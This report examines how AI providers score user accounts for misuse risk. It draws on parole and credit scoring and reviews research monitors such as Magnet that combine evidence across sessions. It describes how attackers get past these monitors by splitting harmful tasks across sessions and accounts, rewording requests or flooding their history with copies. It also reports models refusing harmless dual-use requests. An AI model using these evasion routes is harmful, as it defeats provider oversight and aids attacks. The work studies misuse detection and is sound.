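# Scoring AI users for misuse risk: how accurate and how legitimate it is

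## What a risk score for a person is, and how to measure its errors

An account risk score is any number, tier or count of flags that ranks the accounts on an AI system by how likely their users are to misuse it. Misuse means using the system to cause harm or prepare to cause it, and a flag is an automated mark that a message, conversation or account may involve misuse. Companies that run large AI models act on these scores by watching some accounts more closely, having the model refuse more of their requests, or suspending or closing them. Parole boards, lenders and psychiatric hospitals have scored people for much longer, and much of what we know about how risk scores go wrong comes from their experience.

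Suppose two people open accounts with the same provider. One is a software tester whom a client has hired to find security holes in its product, and the other wants to break into that product and sell what he finds. Over a month, both ask the model to look for flaws in source code, explain a crash, and write a short program that proves a flaw is real. Their messages look much alike because such requests are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a defender might send to patch the code and an attacker to exploit it. At the end of the month, the provider has a long record of each person's requests and must decide what to do about each account.

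The score's accuracy depends on how often it gets such decisions wrong, which one can measure with counts, at least in principle. Even a very accurate score would not settle whether it is legitimate for the provider to restrict the researcher because her record resembles the records of people who did harm.

### Judging a request, a conversation or an account

A provider can judge a request without assessing the person who sent it. If a message asks for working ransomware, the model can refuse whoever is asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model with strong hacking abilities, describes a monitor that works this way. A fast classifier flags messages about biology or cybersecurity, then a second, slower model decides whether the reply violates policy and, if so, blocks it. If the monitor blocks a reply by mistake, the user loses one answer.

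A conversation can provide more evidence of a user's intent than a single message. In the hard cases that OpenAI uses to test how its models handle violence and self-harm, usually no single message reveals that intent, but the whole conversation may. The judgement still concerns one conversation, and it can end when the conversation ends.

Some patterns appear only across weeks of use. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives an example from Anthropic: a user who has the model click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. A single click looks the same in both cases, but ten thousand clicks may reveal the difference. The problem is more serious with hacking, because a user can spread individually permissible steps over many sessions and combine them afterwards.

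When a provider judges an account, it forms an opinion about the user and applies it to requests the user has not yet made, including ones unrelated to those that raised suspicion. An error therefore affects the user's later requests too. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain". It is even coarser when the account belongs to a business with thousands of customers. According to OpenAI's developer page *Cybersecurity checks*, a business that does not label its end users separately may temporarily lose access for everyone when suspicious traffic passes a threshold.

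Not all detector designers want people to take this step. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) presents a method for finding risk factors for psychological harm in chatbot conversations. The method scores only the AI's replies, and the paper cautions against using the detections to judge specific users.

A user can breach a provider's policy without doing harm, so the number of banned accounts is not an estimate of the number of misusers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, but the company's grounds for action include its terms of service and its list of supported regions as well as its rules on use. For example, someone who signs up from an unsupported country to get help with an essay breaks a rule without harming anyone.

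### A century of actuarial tools

An actuarial tool is a fixed statistical rule that turns facts about a person into an estimated probability of a future act. The method comes from life insurers, who tabulated deaths by age and projected the rates forward. According to *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955), Hornell Hart was among the first to suggest, in 1923, that parole boards could use the same method for prisoners. The Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess did so in 1928.

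In the mid-1920s, Illinois parole officials had more than seven thousand prisoners to deal with and gave each man two or three minutes, if they saw him at all, so the state had good reason to be interested in a risk score (Harcourt, 2003, *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*). Burgess took the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons, 1,000 from each. He compared those who violated parole with those who did not on 21 items, including the type of offence, the number of accomplices, the man's work record, his age and his father's nationality. A man earned one point for every item on which his category had a lower violation rate than the average, and his score was the total. In Burgess's published table, 1.5% of the men with 16 or more points violated parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four.

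Burgess sorted the men into social types that look strange now, such as "hobo", "gangster" and "ne'er-do-well". These types did not predict violations consistently, since 14.3% of the hobos from Pontiac prison violated parole but 70.5% of those from Joliet did. Some of these groups may have been small, but a gap that wide is a reason to be careful about applying a predictor from one population to another. How the predictors were combined made little difference. Schuessler reports that when George Vold gave the better predictors more weight in a study of 1,192 Minnesota cases, the new scores ranked the men almost as the unweighted ones had (a correlation of .92). Lloyd Ohlin later cut the Illinois list from 21 items to 12 without loss.

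Illinois began to use the method in 1932–33 and hired a "Sociologist and Actuary" to run it. According to Harcourt, only one other state had adopted it by 1961. The method became accepted in the 1970s, with shorter lists of factors that relied heavily on criminal record. For instance, most of the seven items in the federal Salient Factor Score concerned past offending.

Credit scoring developed in a similar way. In the early schemes Kiviat (2019) describes, lenders gave professionals more points than labourers and home owners more than renters, then lent to anyone whose total passed a set mark. David Durand is usually credited with the first statistical study of who repays, published in 1941. FICO, founded in 1956, at first built a separate score for each lender because, according to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*, a bank's customers were statistically different from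 a department store's. It didn't introduce a general-purpose score until 1989.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave actuarial prediction its standard definition in a 1954 book comparing formulas with expert judgement. He called it "the mechanical combining of information for classification purposes", and the probability it produces is an observed frequency. The tools of the 1990s fit this definition well. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (1993) adds up twelve items and places each man in one of nine risk groups. Its Canadian developers based it on about 600 men from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital. Static-99 does much the same for sexual reoffending, using ten items. COMPAS, a commercial tool used by American courts, gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 and is best known for a dispute over its errors among Black and white defendants.

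All these tools take a short list of facts, mostly about the past, and produce a rank, a band or a percentage. The percentage describes a group, because it is the share of people with the same score in the past who did the act. An account score uses different inputs. The provider holds the user's own words, often a great many of them, but usually knows little about the user's life. The output is of the same kind, and the same measures of error apply.

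### The four outcomes of a flag

A provider that acts on a score has to pick a threshold, the score above which it does something. That turns the score into a yes-or-no flag, and a flag can turn out in four ways. It can mark a misuser (a true positive) or an innocent user (a false positive). Where there is no flag, the provider has either missed a misuser (a false negative) or rightly left an innocent user alone (a true negative). Take an invented provider with 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to misusers:

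| | Misusers | Innocent users | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| All accounts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all accounts that belong to misusers, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of misusers whom the score flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Medicine calls it sensitivity. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that the score flags, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to misusers, 80 out of 278, or about 29%. Medicine and criminology call it positive predictive value.

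People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. In the table, the false positive rate is 2%, but precision is only 29%, so 71% of flagged users are innocent. The two rates differ because the false positive rate divides by the number of innocent users, while precision divides by the number of flagged users. Before the researcher in the opening case signs up, the false positive rate gives her chance of being flagged if she is a typical innocent user, though a security tester probably isn't. Once she is flagged, a reviewer who knows nothing else about her should start from the precision when estimating whether the flag is correct.

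Overall accuracy, the share of accounts that the flag sorts correctly, is close to useless here. It is 97.8% in the table, but a provider that never flagged anybody would score 99%. Criminologists ran into the same problem. Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan compared 22 published parole tables with making the same prediction for everybody, and Schuessler reports that the tables cut the errors by only 16% on average.

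Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The counts that Schuessler reprints from Burgess cover 1,000 men, of whom 285 violated parole. Flagging everyone with nine points or fewer catches 71% of the violators (the recall), but it also flags 27% of the men who kept parole (the false positive rate), and only 51% of the flagged men are violators (the precision). Flagging only those with six points or fewer raises precision to 69% but lowers recall to 27%. No threshold eliminates both errors, because violators and non-violators often had the same score.

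Detectors of AI misuse show the same trade-off. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested a detector that judged each session separately. It had a precision of 96.2% and a recall of 44.6%, so its flags were nearly always right, but it missed more than half of the attacks. Their own method, which pools what a user has obtained over many sessions, reached a recall of 75.0%. They tested both on a balanced set of 336 scenarios, in which attacks were common by design. In ordinary traffic, recall may stay about the same if the attacks are similar, but precision will fall because there are far more innocent users to flag by mistake.

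### Ranking people and stating their risk

Recall, precision and the false positive rate all depend on the threshold. To compare scores without choosing one threshold, researchers often use the AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen misuser scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent user, with a tie counted as half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Burgess's table has an AUC of about 0.79, so a randomly chosen man who broke parole has a worse score than a randomly chosen man who did not about 79 times in 100. This figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because Burgess built the scoring rule from the same records used to test it.

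The AUC measures only how well the scores rank users, so dividing every user's score by ten would leave it unchanged. Calibration measures whether the scores match actual rates of misuse. Of the accounts scored at 10%, about 10% should turn out to be misusers. Illinois's 1938 parole table failed this kind of test. Michael Hakeem compared its predictions with the conduct of 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. In every risk band, fewer men violated parole than predicted, by about 13% on average according to Schuessler. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* warns that the calibration of scores for AI systems depends on the mix of conversations, so a developer should not assume that it carries over from test data to live use.

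### How AI accounts differ from parolees

All of this was worked out on people whose situation differs from an AI user's in at least three ways, most of which make the provider's task harder.

Misuse is much rarer than parole violation. Of the men in Burgess's table, 28.5% broke parole. If the invented flag from the table above had the same recall and false positive rate among those men as it has at a base rate of 1%, the higher base rate alone would raise the share of its flags that are correct from 29% to about 94%.

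Users can also adapt to avoid a high score. Someone who wants to misuse an AI system can reword a request, invent a job that explains it, or open a second account, whereas a prisoner could not change his age at parole or the number of his accomplices. Isak and Dressman assume that an attacker uses only one account, and say that defending against attackers who use more remains to be done. Honest users have less reason to evade a score, so one that is easy to evade may end up burdening them most.

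Finally, the provider sees the conversation but seldom learns what the user did with it. Once it has closed an account, it also cannot observe what the user would have gone on to do there. A parole board, by contrast, had a record of violations, though only of those that were caught. The provider can estimate the top row of the table by having staff review flagged accounts, though they too must mostly infer intent from text. The bottom row is harder to estimate because the misusers whom the score missed look like everyone else in the provider's records.

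## How AI providers score accounts and what happens to flagged users

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI explains how it judges users from the messages they send. OpenAI has good reason to care who uses Astra, the first model it has rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

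OpenAI's case for looking beyond single replies is clearest in biology. The company expects that someone building a weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps, so it worries less about one harmful answer slipping through. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make the process slow and difficult. If OpenAI is right, its monitors can miss some messages and still be effective, as long as they catch users who keep coming back. The argument is weaker for hacking, where one working exploit may be enough to do serious damage, though OpenAI assesses risk there over whole operations too.

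### From a message to a flagged account

The first stage of OpenAI's misuse monitor runs fast classifiers on every conversation. Some use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The classifiers sort only by topic, so a student revising for a virology exam will probably trigger one.

The slower second-stage model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, sorts replies by category of threat and blocks those in high-risk categories. OpenAI acknowledges that some of what the model blocks is dual-use. Its examples include large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents, attacks that chain several exploits together, and help troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. People with trusted access can get some of this help, but a university virologist without that access may be blocked in the same way as someone planning an attack.

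When an account reaches defined risk thresholds, OpenAI may escalate it for deeper automated review and, in certain cases, human review. The company may also act against dual-use requests if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation towards harm. For hacking, these signs can include repeated attempts to chain exploits or research vulnerabilities at scale, and for biology, repeated attempts to get help specific enough to act on. Repeated attempts are good evidence of bad intent only if innocent users rarely make them, and professional security testers routinely do what the hacking examples describe.

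People play a larger part when the concern is violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess the accounts and conversations that automated tools flag. They read the surrounding conversation, look for patterns of behaviour over time, and decide whether the user has broken the rules or may commit violence. They then investigate further or dismiss the flag. In the most worrying cases, investigators assess the overall risk "using structured criteria". These criteria sound much like the checklists psychiatric hospitals use, but OpenAI does not list them. A case that reaches the end of this process may go to the police. For hacking and biology, the system card promises human review only "in certain cases", so automated tools alone may decide some restrictions there.

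### From a short delay to a ban

OpenAI can respond to a flagged account in many ways. It does not describe a fixed order for these responses, and its practice varies by product. The table below combines the responses in the system card with those on OpenAI's help and developer pages.

| Response | What changes for the user | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Extra check on one request | The reply arrives late or not at all | When the check finishes |
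| Extra checks on the whole account | Any request to certain models may take longer | After a temporary period, which new risky activity extends |
| Additional monitoring | Possibly nothing the user can see | Not stated |
| More conservative refusal boundary | The model refuses most dual-use help | Not stated |
| Prompt to apply for trusted access | The user can ask for vetting | When OpenAI decides on the application |
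| Warning | The user receives a notice | Continued violations may lead to closure |
| Loss of certain models or capabilities | Requests fail | After seven days in some cases, otherwise not stated |
| Block on one end user of a business customer | All of that person's requests fail | OpenAI cannot currently lift it |
| Suspension | The user loses access for a time | When the period ends, or on appeal |
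| Ban | The account closes, possibly with the user's other accounts | On a successful appeal |

The more conservative refusal boundary is a second, stricter set of limits on what the model will help with. OpenAI trained Astra to follow these limits when they are switched on, and it applies them to accounts it has assessed as higher risk. In cybersecurity, the stricter setting rules out most of the dual-use help that the standard policy allows. Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question and get different answers because OpenAI has assessed their accounts differently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's monitors take in more context when they watch high-risk users.

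We know little about how often this boundary blocks legitimate work. When OpenAI tested the biology version, Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for responding safely, but the company doesn't report how often the model refused harmless requests at this setting. At the standard setting, Astra refused about 2% of the harmless biology requests in OpenAI's tests, and it presumably refuses more under a boundary that excludes more dual-use work. OpenAI also doesn't say in the card whether it tells users that it has switched them to the stricter setting, or how an account gets back to the standard one. Users who don't know about the switch can't appeal it, and may conclude that the model isn't useful for their work.

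When a business builds OpenAI's models into its own software, OpenAI may withdraw the business's access to the relevant models for seven days if suspicious hacking-related activity passes a threshold. A business that needs access back sooner has to contact support. If the business labels its end users separately, OpenAI may cut off only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI says it is still calibrating these safeguards and expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. Even if that is right, they could still affect a large portion of security researchers' traffic.

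According to OpenAI's developer guide, its system holds back replies to risky biology and chemistry requests while it runs a further check. If a customer's traffic repeatedly reaches high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email, then withdraws access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. When OpenAI has high confidence that a labelled end user has violated its policies, it blocks that person from all its models. It "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so it has no direct way to reverse a mistaken block. It also asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

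OpenAI has called account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and says it is expanding trusted access because its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive uses. Before Astra's release, it also warned that its safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Some of those interruptions come from a separate monitor that checks whether the model itself is acting without permission, so a pause doesn't always mean that OpenAI suspects the user. The safeguards have since become stricter. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), OpenAI said that those it introduced with GPT-6.2 in November may constrain some vulnerability research and security testing.

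### Extra checks on every request

OpenAI can run additional checks on all of a user's requests because some of them looked risky. An earlier version of an OpenAI help page, written for GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra, lists two triggers for these checks. The first is the content of the current request or reply, and the second is a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that automated systems identify as potentially risky. When the second applies, checks may run on every request the account sends to Sol and Terra, the two GPT-5.6 models that use them, whatever the topic.

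OpenAI also planned to apply the checks across ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, so a user's activity in one product could lead to checks in the other. A tester who spent the morning analyzing a crash in Codex might find that afternoon that ChatGPT is slow to answer a question about her tax return. If the check finds nothing wrong, she gets her answer. The delay is minor, especially compared with a ban, and OpenAI says that a notice about a check does not by itself mean it has found a violation.

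The checks stop once recent activity no longer meets the criteria and a temporary period has ended. New risky activity can extend that period, so OpenAI gives no fixed duration. This works well for someone who spent a weekend on a hacking puzzle, but someone who makes similar requests every day for work could, judging from the rules, stay under the checks indefinitely.

OpenAI uses thumbs-down feedback to improve its systems, but clicking the button does not remove the checks at once. It asks users to contact support if it repeatedly blocks their harmless requests. A user can also retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that does not use these checks. This suggests that OpenAI worries less about a suspicious account when the model is weaker.

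With some models and in older versions of its apps, OpenAI showed users the message "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". To do this, it must have kept some record of flags across a user's conversations, even if the record only distinguished one flag from several.

OpenAI has since shortened the help page. The newer version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, covers ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's service for developers, but no longer mentions recent account activity, effects across products or how the checks lapse. OpenAI may have changed the mechanism or only simplified the explanation. A user who sees the notice today has less information to work out whether her latest question or her earlier activity triggered it.

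### Safety context

A provider can also use earlier conversations to change how the model responds, without restricting the account. OpenAI calls this "safety context" and describes it as a safeguard that combines safety signals across conversations. For example, a man might write in one conversation that he wants to hurt a former colleague, then ask in a new conversation a few days later how to find out where someone lives. That question looks ordinary unless the model has information from the earlier conversation.

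OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains how ChatGPT uses information from earlier conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about relevant things the user said before. ChatGPT can use a note when a later conversation raises a serious safety concern, for example to calm the situation or to leave out dangerous details. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time and says they are not a general memory of the user. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped OpenAI decide when the model should write a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

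In OpenAI's own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the safety updates improved safe responses across conversations by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, with risk that became clearer over time. They show that the model can use a warning about a real risk, but they cannot show how often the system writes a worrying note about a novelist or someone who was joking. Somewhat reassuringly, OpenAI found that people had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the summaries and those written without them.

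The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, over more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a note can affect a conversation in which the user never said what the note describes. The announcement does not mention any way for users to read or correct a note.

In May 2026 OpenAI used the summaries only for self-harm and harm to others, and said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. By September, it reported that its cybersecurity safeguards had become better at handling context from several conversations, but did not say whether they use the same kind of summaries. The purpose may differ too, since a safety summary helps the model choose a better reply, while a monitor that sees more of a high-risk user's history can also produce evidence for a ban.

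### Breaking the rules without meaning harm

Providers also restrict many accounts without guessing whether the user means harm. OpenAI's help page about warnings and closures lists spam, abnormal usage that raises compliance concerns, and sharing an account or access key in breach of its terms. OpenAI may also disable the account of someone who fails to complete a required identity or age check. The same page covers child exploitation, fraud and facilitating violence, so we can infer very little about what someone did from the fact that OpenAI closed their account. As its ban figures show, Anthropic also closes accounts for reasons such as use from an unsupported region.

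Some alerts concern account security rather than misuse by the owner. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a 'Suspicious Activity Alert?'* explains that an alert can follow a login from an unexpected place, a sudden spike in use or an unusual number of simultaneous sessions, all signs that someone else may have got into the account. The owner may be the victim, and the sensible response is to change the password.

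These kinds of enforcement need different evidence. A provider only has to check its records to see whether a user missed a deadline for an age check. To decide whether she intends to break into a company's network, it has to interpret what she wrote and predict what she will do. A single error rate for both can hide serious problems with the judgements about intent. Say a provider closes 1,000 accounts over missed identity checks, all correctly, and ten over suspected attack planning, all wrongly. Its overall error rate is about 1%, even though all its judgements about intent were wrong.

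Some misuse, such as phishing, both breaks the rules and harms people. An attempt to get round a model's safeguards may be an attack or a researcher's test. Accounts can also be shared or resold. If five people use one login, their requests go into a single record, and a score based on that record may not accurately describe any of them.

### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic uses a similar first stage but has said less about how it reaches a decision on an account. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), its classifiers are Claude models prompted or trained to detect particular types of violation. Several can run at once while the conversation continues. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, and says it takes "account-level actions for violative accounts", which could mean anything from a warning to a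 ban. The overview does not explain how Anthropic combines flags from different classifiers, or how many it takes before Anthropic acts.

More is public about the restrictions Anthropic applies to individual requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, its general-access model, describes extra safeguards that prevent certain dual-use tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. On the earlier Fable 5, some questions switched the user to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered the switch "sometimes comically" broad. Users at least see a notice when the filters step in, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. A virologist who sees one knows immediately that her question caused the switch and that the stronger model could have given a better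 answer.

Interconnects also quotes early data from Anthropic showing that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to a weaker model. This is reassuring about a typical session, but we can't tell from it how many switches were mistakes or what share of users were affected. If 5% of sessions triggered a switch at random, a user with 20 sessions would have about a 64% chance of at least one. In practice, switches probably cluster among people who work in biology or security, so most users would see fewer than this and some professionals many more.

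Anthropic can look across sessions, as its method for telling a website tester from a click farm showed. Mowshowitz notes that Fable users must let the company keep their data for 30 days. A month of conversations can reveal many patterns, but we can't tell from the retention rule alone whether Anthropic uses those patterns to score accounts.

### What is not public

The section on these safeguards in the GPT-6 Astra system card summarizes a longer internal report. OpenAI says it left out details unsuitable for publication, such as information attackers might use. This is a fair reason to keep some things secret, but it justifies some omissions better than others.

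OpenAI has not published a list of the features it uses to assess an account. The card and the help pages indicate that the topic, severity and number of recent requests matter. OpenAI also refers to "a variety of signals" from an account's behaviour, but does not say whether these include the account's age, the payment method, the country or the user's stated profession. Publishing a long list of features could help an attacker look innocent, but OpenAI could say that it does not use some sensitive ones, such as nationality, without revealing much that would help an attacker.

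The weights are missing too. One blatant request for a working attack might count for more than fifty borderline ones, or every flag might count the same. The difference matters a great deal to security testers, who make dozens of borderline requests and may never make a blatant one.

OpenAI says it has thresholds that vary between products, but doesn't give their values. The case for secrecy is strong, since an attacker who knew that the tenth flag triggers a review could stop at nine. But secrecy also makes it hard for honest users to stay below the limit.

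Publishing the false positive rate for accounts would probably help attackers much less. If OpenAI announced that it restricts one innocent account in a thousand, an attacker would learn roughly how strict the system is, but little about how to avoid detection. OpenAI does test its misuse monitor on a mix of borderline conversations from real use, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples. Such a test can measure how well the monitor handles difficult conversations, but not the share of innocent users who end up with a stricter model or no account.

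It is unclear whether OpenAI calculates a numerical score. It writes of accounts "assessed as higher risk" and, in its *Safety overview* (2026), of users "flagged as potentially high risk". These phrases imply at least two tiers, which is enough to rank accounts and to produce false positives. The tiers may be based on a probability, a count of flags or a reasoning model's written verdict. Someone with access to OpenAI's data could measure how many flagged users turn out to be misusers, but could check calibration only if OpenAI calculates a probability.

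Individual users may not learn much more about their own cases. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, a reply suggests that work on an HTML and CSS editor may have triggered an automated detector. It advises the user to appeal, but warns that details of the detection "may not always be available". This is one person's case, and the warning may have had another cause. Still, a user in that position has to argue that the warning is wrong without knowing which messages led to it.

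## Combining evidence from many conversations into one account record

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how they combine flags from different conversations, so most of what we know comes from researchers who have built and tested their own monitors. These monitors are meant to catch users who split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and ask for each in a separate conversation. A monitor that checks one conversation at a time will miss this.

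In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers went after about thirty targets and divided the work into small jobs that looked like routine defensive security. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Individual questions in a misuse attempt can look ordinary. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Among other things, he had asked ChatGPT whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Plenty of people ask that before a holiday, so a provider could only have learned something from it by combining it with his other questions.

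Isak and Dressman, whose detector Magnet appeared above, measured how much splitting a task helps an attacker. They gave nine models two harmful tasks, building a phishing kit (a fake login page and email for stealing passwords) and making a petrol bomb. Over 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% when they made the request all at once, 26% when they spread it over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when they spread it across separate sessions. A run counted as a success once it reached half the points on a scoring list, so some successes were incomplete. Splitting the task made little difference with two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

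### How Magnet works

Magnet starts from experts' lists of the capabilities an attacker would need for each kind of attack. A capability is something usable that the AI has produced, such as working code or a set of instructions. After each session, a language model reads the AI's outputs, but not the user's messages, and marks which listed capabilities the session produced. Magnet then takes the union of each user's marks across sessions, so a capability produced in any session stays on the user's record permanently.

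The marks from each session form a string of ones and zeros, labeled v₁, v₂, and so on. The user's record is V = v₁ OR v₂ OR …, which has a one wherever any session had a one. If an attack needs n capabilities and the record contains k of them, Magnet flags the user once k/n reaches a threshold that the provider sets.

Suppose an attack needs five capabilities and the threshold is 80%. A user who obtains two of them in March, one in May and one in June has four of the five, so Magnet flags the account in June, although no session produced more than two. Repeated requests for the same capability add nothing to the record, and neither do unrelated chats, however many there are.

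A reviewer can also see why Magnet flagged someone, for example because the account has four of the five parts of a phishing kit. If the provider told the user that reason, a flagged web developer could reply that she built the login page for a client.

### How well Magnet did

On their 336 scenarios, Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with the per-session detector described earlier and with a compression detector. The compression detector picks the 20 messages from a user's whole history that most resemble the listed capabilities, and a language model gives one verdict on them. All three detectors use Gemini 3.5 Flash as the language model. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

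| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 |
| Compression | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 |

Magnet's precision and the counts in the last two columns are inferences based on the assumption that the balanced test set had as many attacks as harmless scenarios. They reproduce every percentage that Isak and Dressman give.

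Most of the improvement seems to come from looking across sessions at all, which raised the number of attacks caught from 75 to 121. Magnet's method of doing this caught only five more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Magnet's advantage may be larger when an attacker floods the history with copies of one session, but the evidence for this comes mostly from the tests with 20 and 25 copies. With 25 copies, the compression detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. With 15 copies, the compression detector did better than Magnet, by 71% to 62%. Magnet's recall shouldn't have changed, because a union ignores copies. It varied between 62% and 73%, which suggests a lot of noise in the measurements.

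Isak and Dressman acknowledge other limits. They studied only two kinds of harm, and Magnet can't detect an attack unless an expert has already written a list for it. They also assumed that attackers do not adapt to the detector. The harmless scenarios came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and from attacks that had failed. Isak and Dressman did not separately test professionals with long histories of dual-use work, whom Magnet seems most likely to flag by mistake. Even the error rate on these easier cases, 6 in 168 (about 3.6%), would make most flags wrong if misuse is rare.

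The F1 score hides this problem because it depends on how common attacks are in the test. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore reports recall at a fixed limit on false positives instead of F1.

### Monitors that keep the most suspicious evidence

The 2025 monitor from Brown and colleagues scores every prompt for harm and keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones from the user's whole history, instead of a list of capabilities. A monitor that reads only the last few dozen prompts is easy to defeat, because harmless prompts soon push the harmful ones out of view. A language model reads the saved prompts and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the system refuses that user's later requests.

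They tested it on simulated users with 10 to 400 prompts each. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for scoring single prompts to 0.86 for scoring users. With a smaller model they had trained on the same kind of attack, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A user's history therefore seems to help most when the judge is good at reasoning about it. Mixing in many harmless prompts still raised the false positive rate considerably for every classifier they tried.

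Showing a judge only an account's most suspicious prompts can make heavy users look worse than light users who behave the same way. Suppose the judge sees the 30 worst prompts, and 5% of a security tester's prompts look suspicious. After she has sent 40 prompts, about two of the 30 look suspicious, and the judge may not be concerned. After 400, about 20 of the 30 do, so she looks much worse even though her behaviour hasn't changed. The judge would need to know how many prompts the 30 were chosen from and, ideally, how many suspicious ones a typical tester has.

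A language model given the full history can still miss attacks spread across sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested a reader that received every incoming message in order. It lost about half its recall when the attacks were visible only across sessions, even though the messages fitted well within the model's input limit. A reader that kept only the 50 most telling fragments did better. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set, and used judges from a single model family, so it's weak evidence about which design is best.

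Two of Azarafrooz's methods would be useful in tests of account scores. He counted false alarms separately for harmless traffic that resembles an attack, and he gave the AI in each scenario a defined job, such as reviewing code, with explicit limits on what it may do. The job and its limits make it fairly clear what counts as a violation. A general chatbot has no such job, so its provider can't use one to decide whether a user's chemistry questions are out of place.

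### Using other people's conversations as evidence

In 2026 Davis Brown, who had also worked on the 2025 monitor, and a new team built one that combines evidence from different accounts. It scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from all users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, or a single request looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether to allow the current request.

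Brown and colleagues hid attacks, each spread over several accounts, in simulated traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of attacks and wrongly refused something in about 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75.0% at a similar error rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% at an error rate of 1.47%, against 55% for the ordinary one. The gains are useful, but harmful conversations are probably much rarer in real traffic than in these tests, and Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

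Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found, among other weaknesses, that ambiguous examples stayed in its memory too long and caused many false positives. The team responded by removing duplicates and showing the judge only the highest-ranked evidence. These changes may help, but they don't resolve the ambiguity in the examples.

This design can also wrongly flag a user because of other people's requests. A penetration tester's request might be allowed one day and blocked a week later because strangers have sent similar requests since. She can't explain those requests, because she didn't write them and will probably never see them.

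A monitor that correctly recognizes a harmful task may not identify where it began. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 transcripts. The better designs ranked split-up tasks well, with an AUC of 0.95, but every monitor was poor at raising its first flag after the AI's first harmful step and before the task was complete. They studied single transcripts, and the problem is presumably harder with months of history. A provider that can't say when the harm began will struggle to tell the user which conversation caused a restriction.

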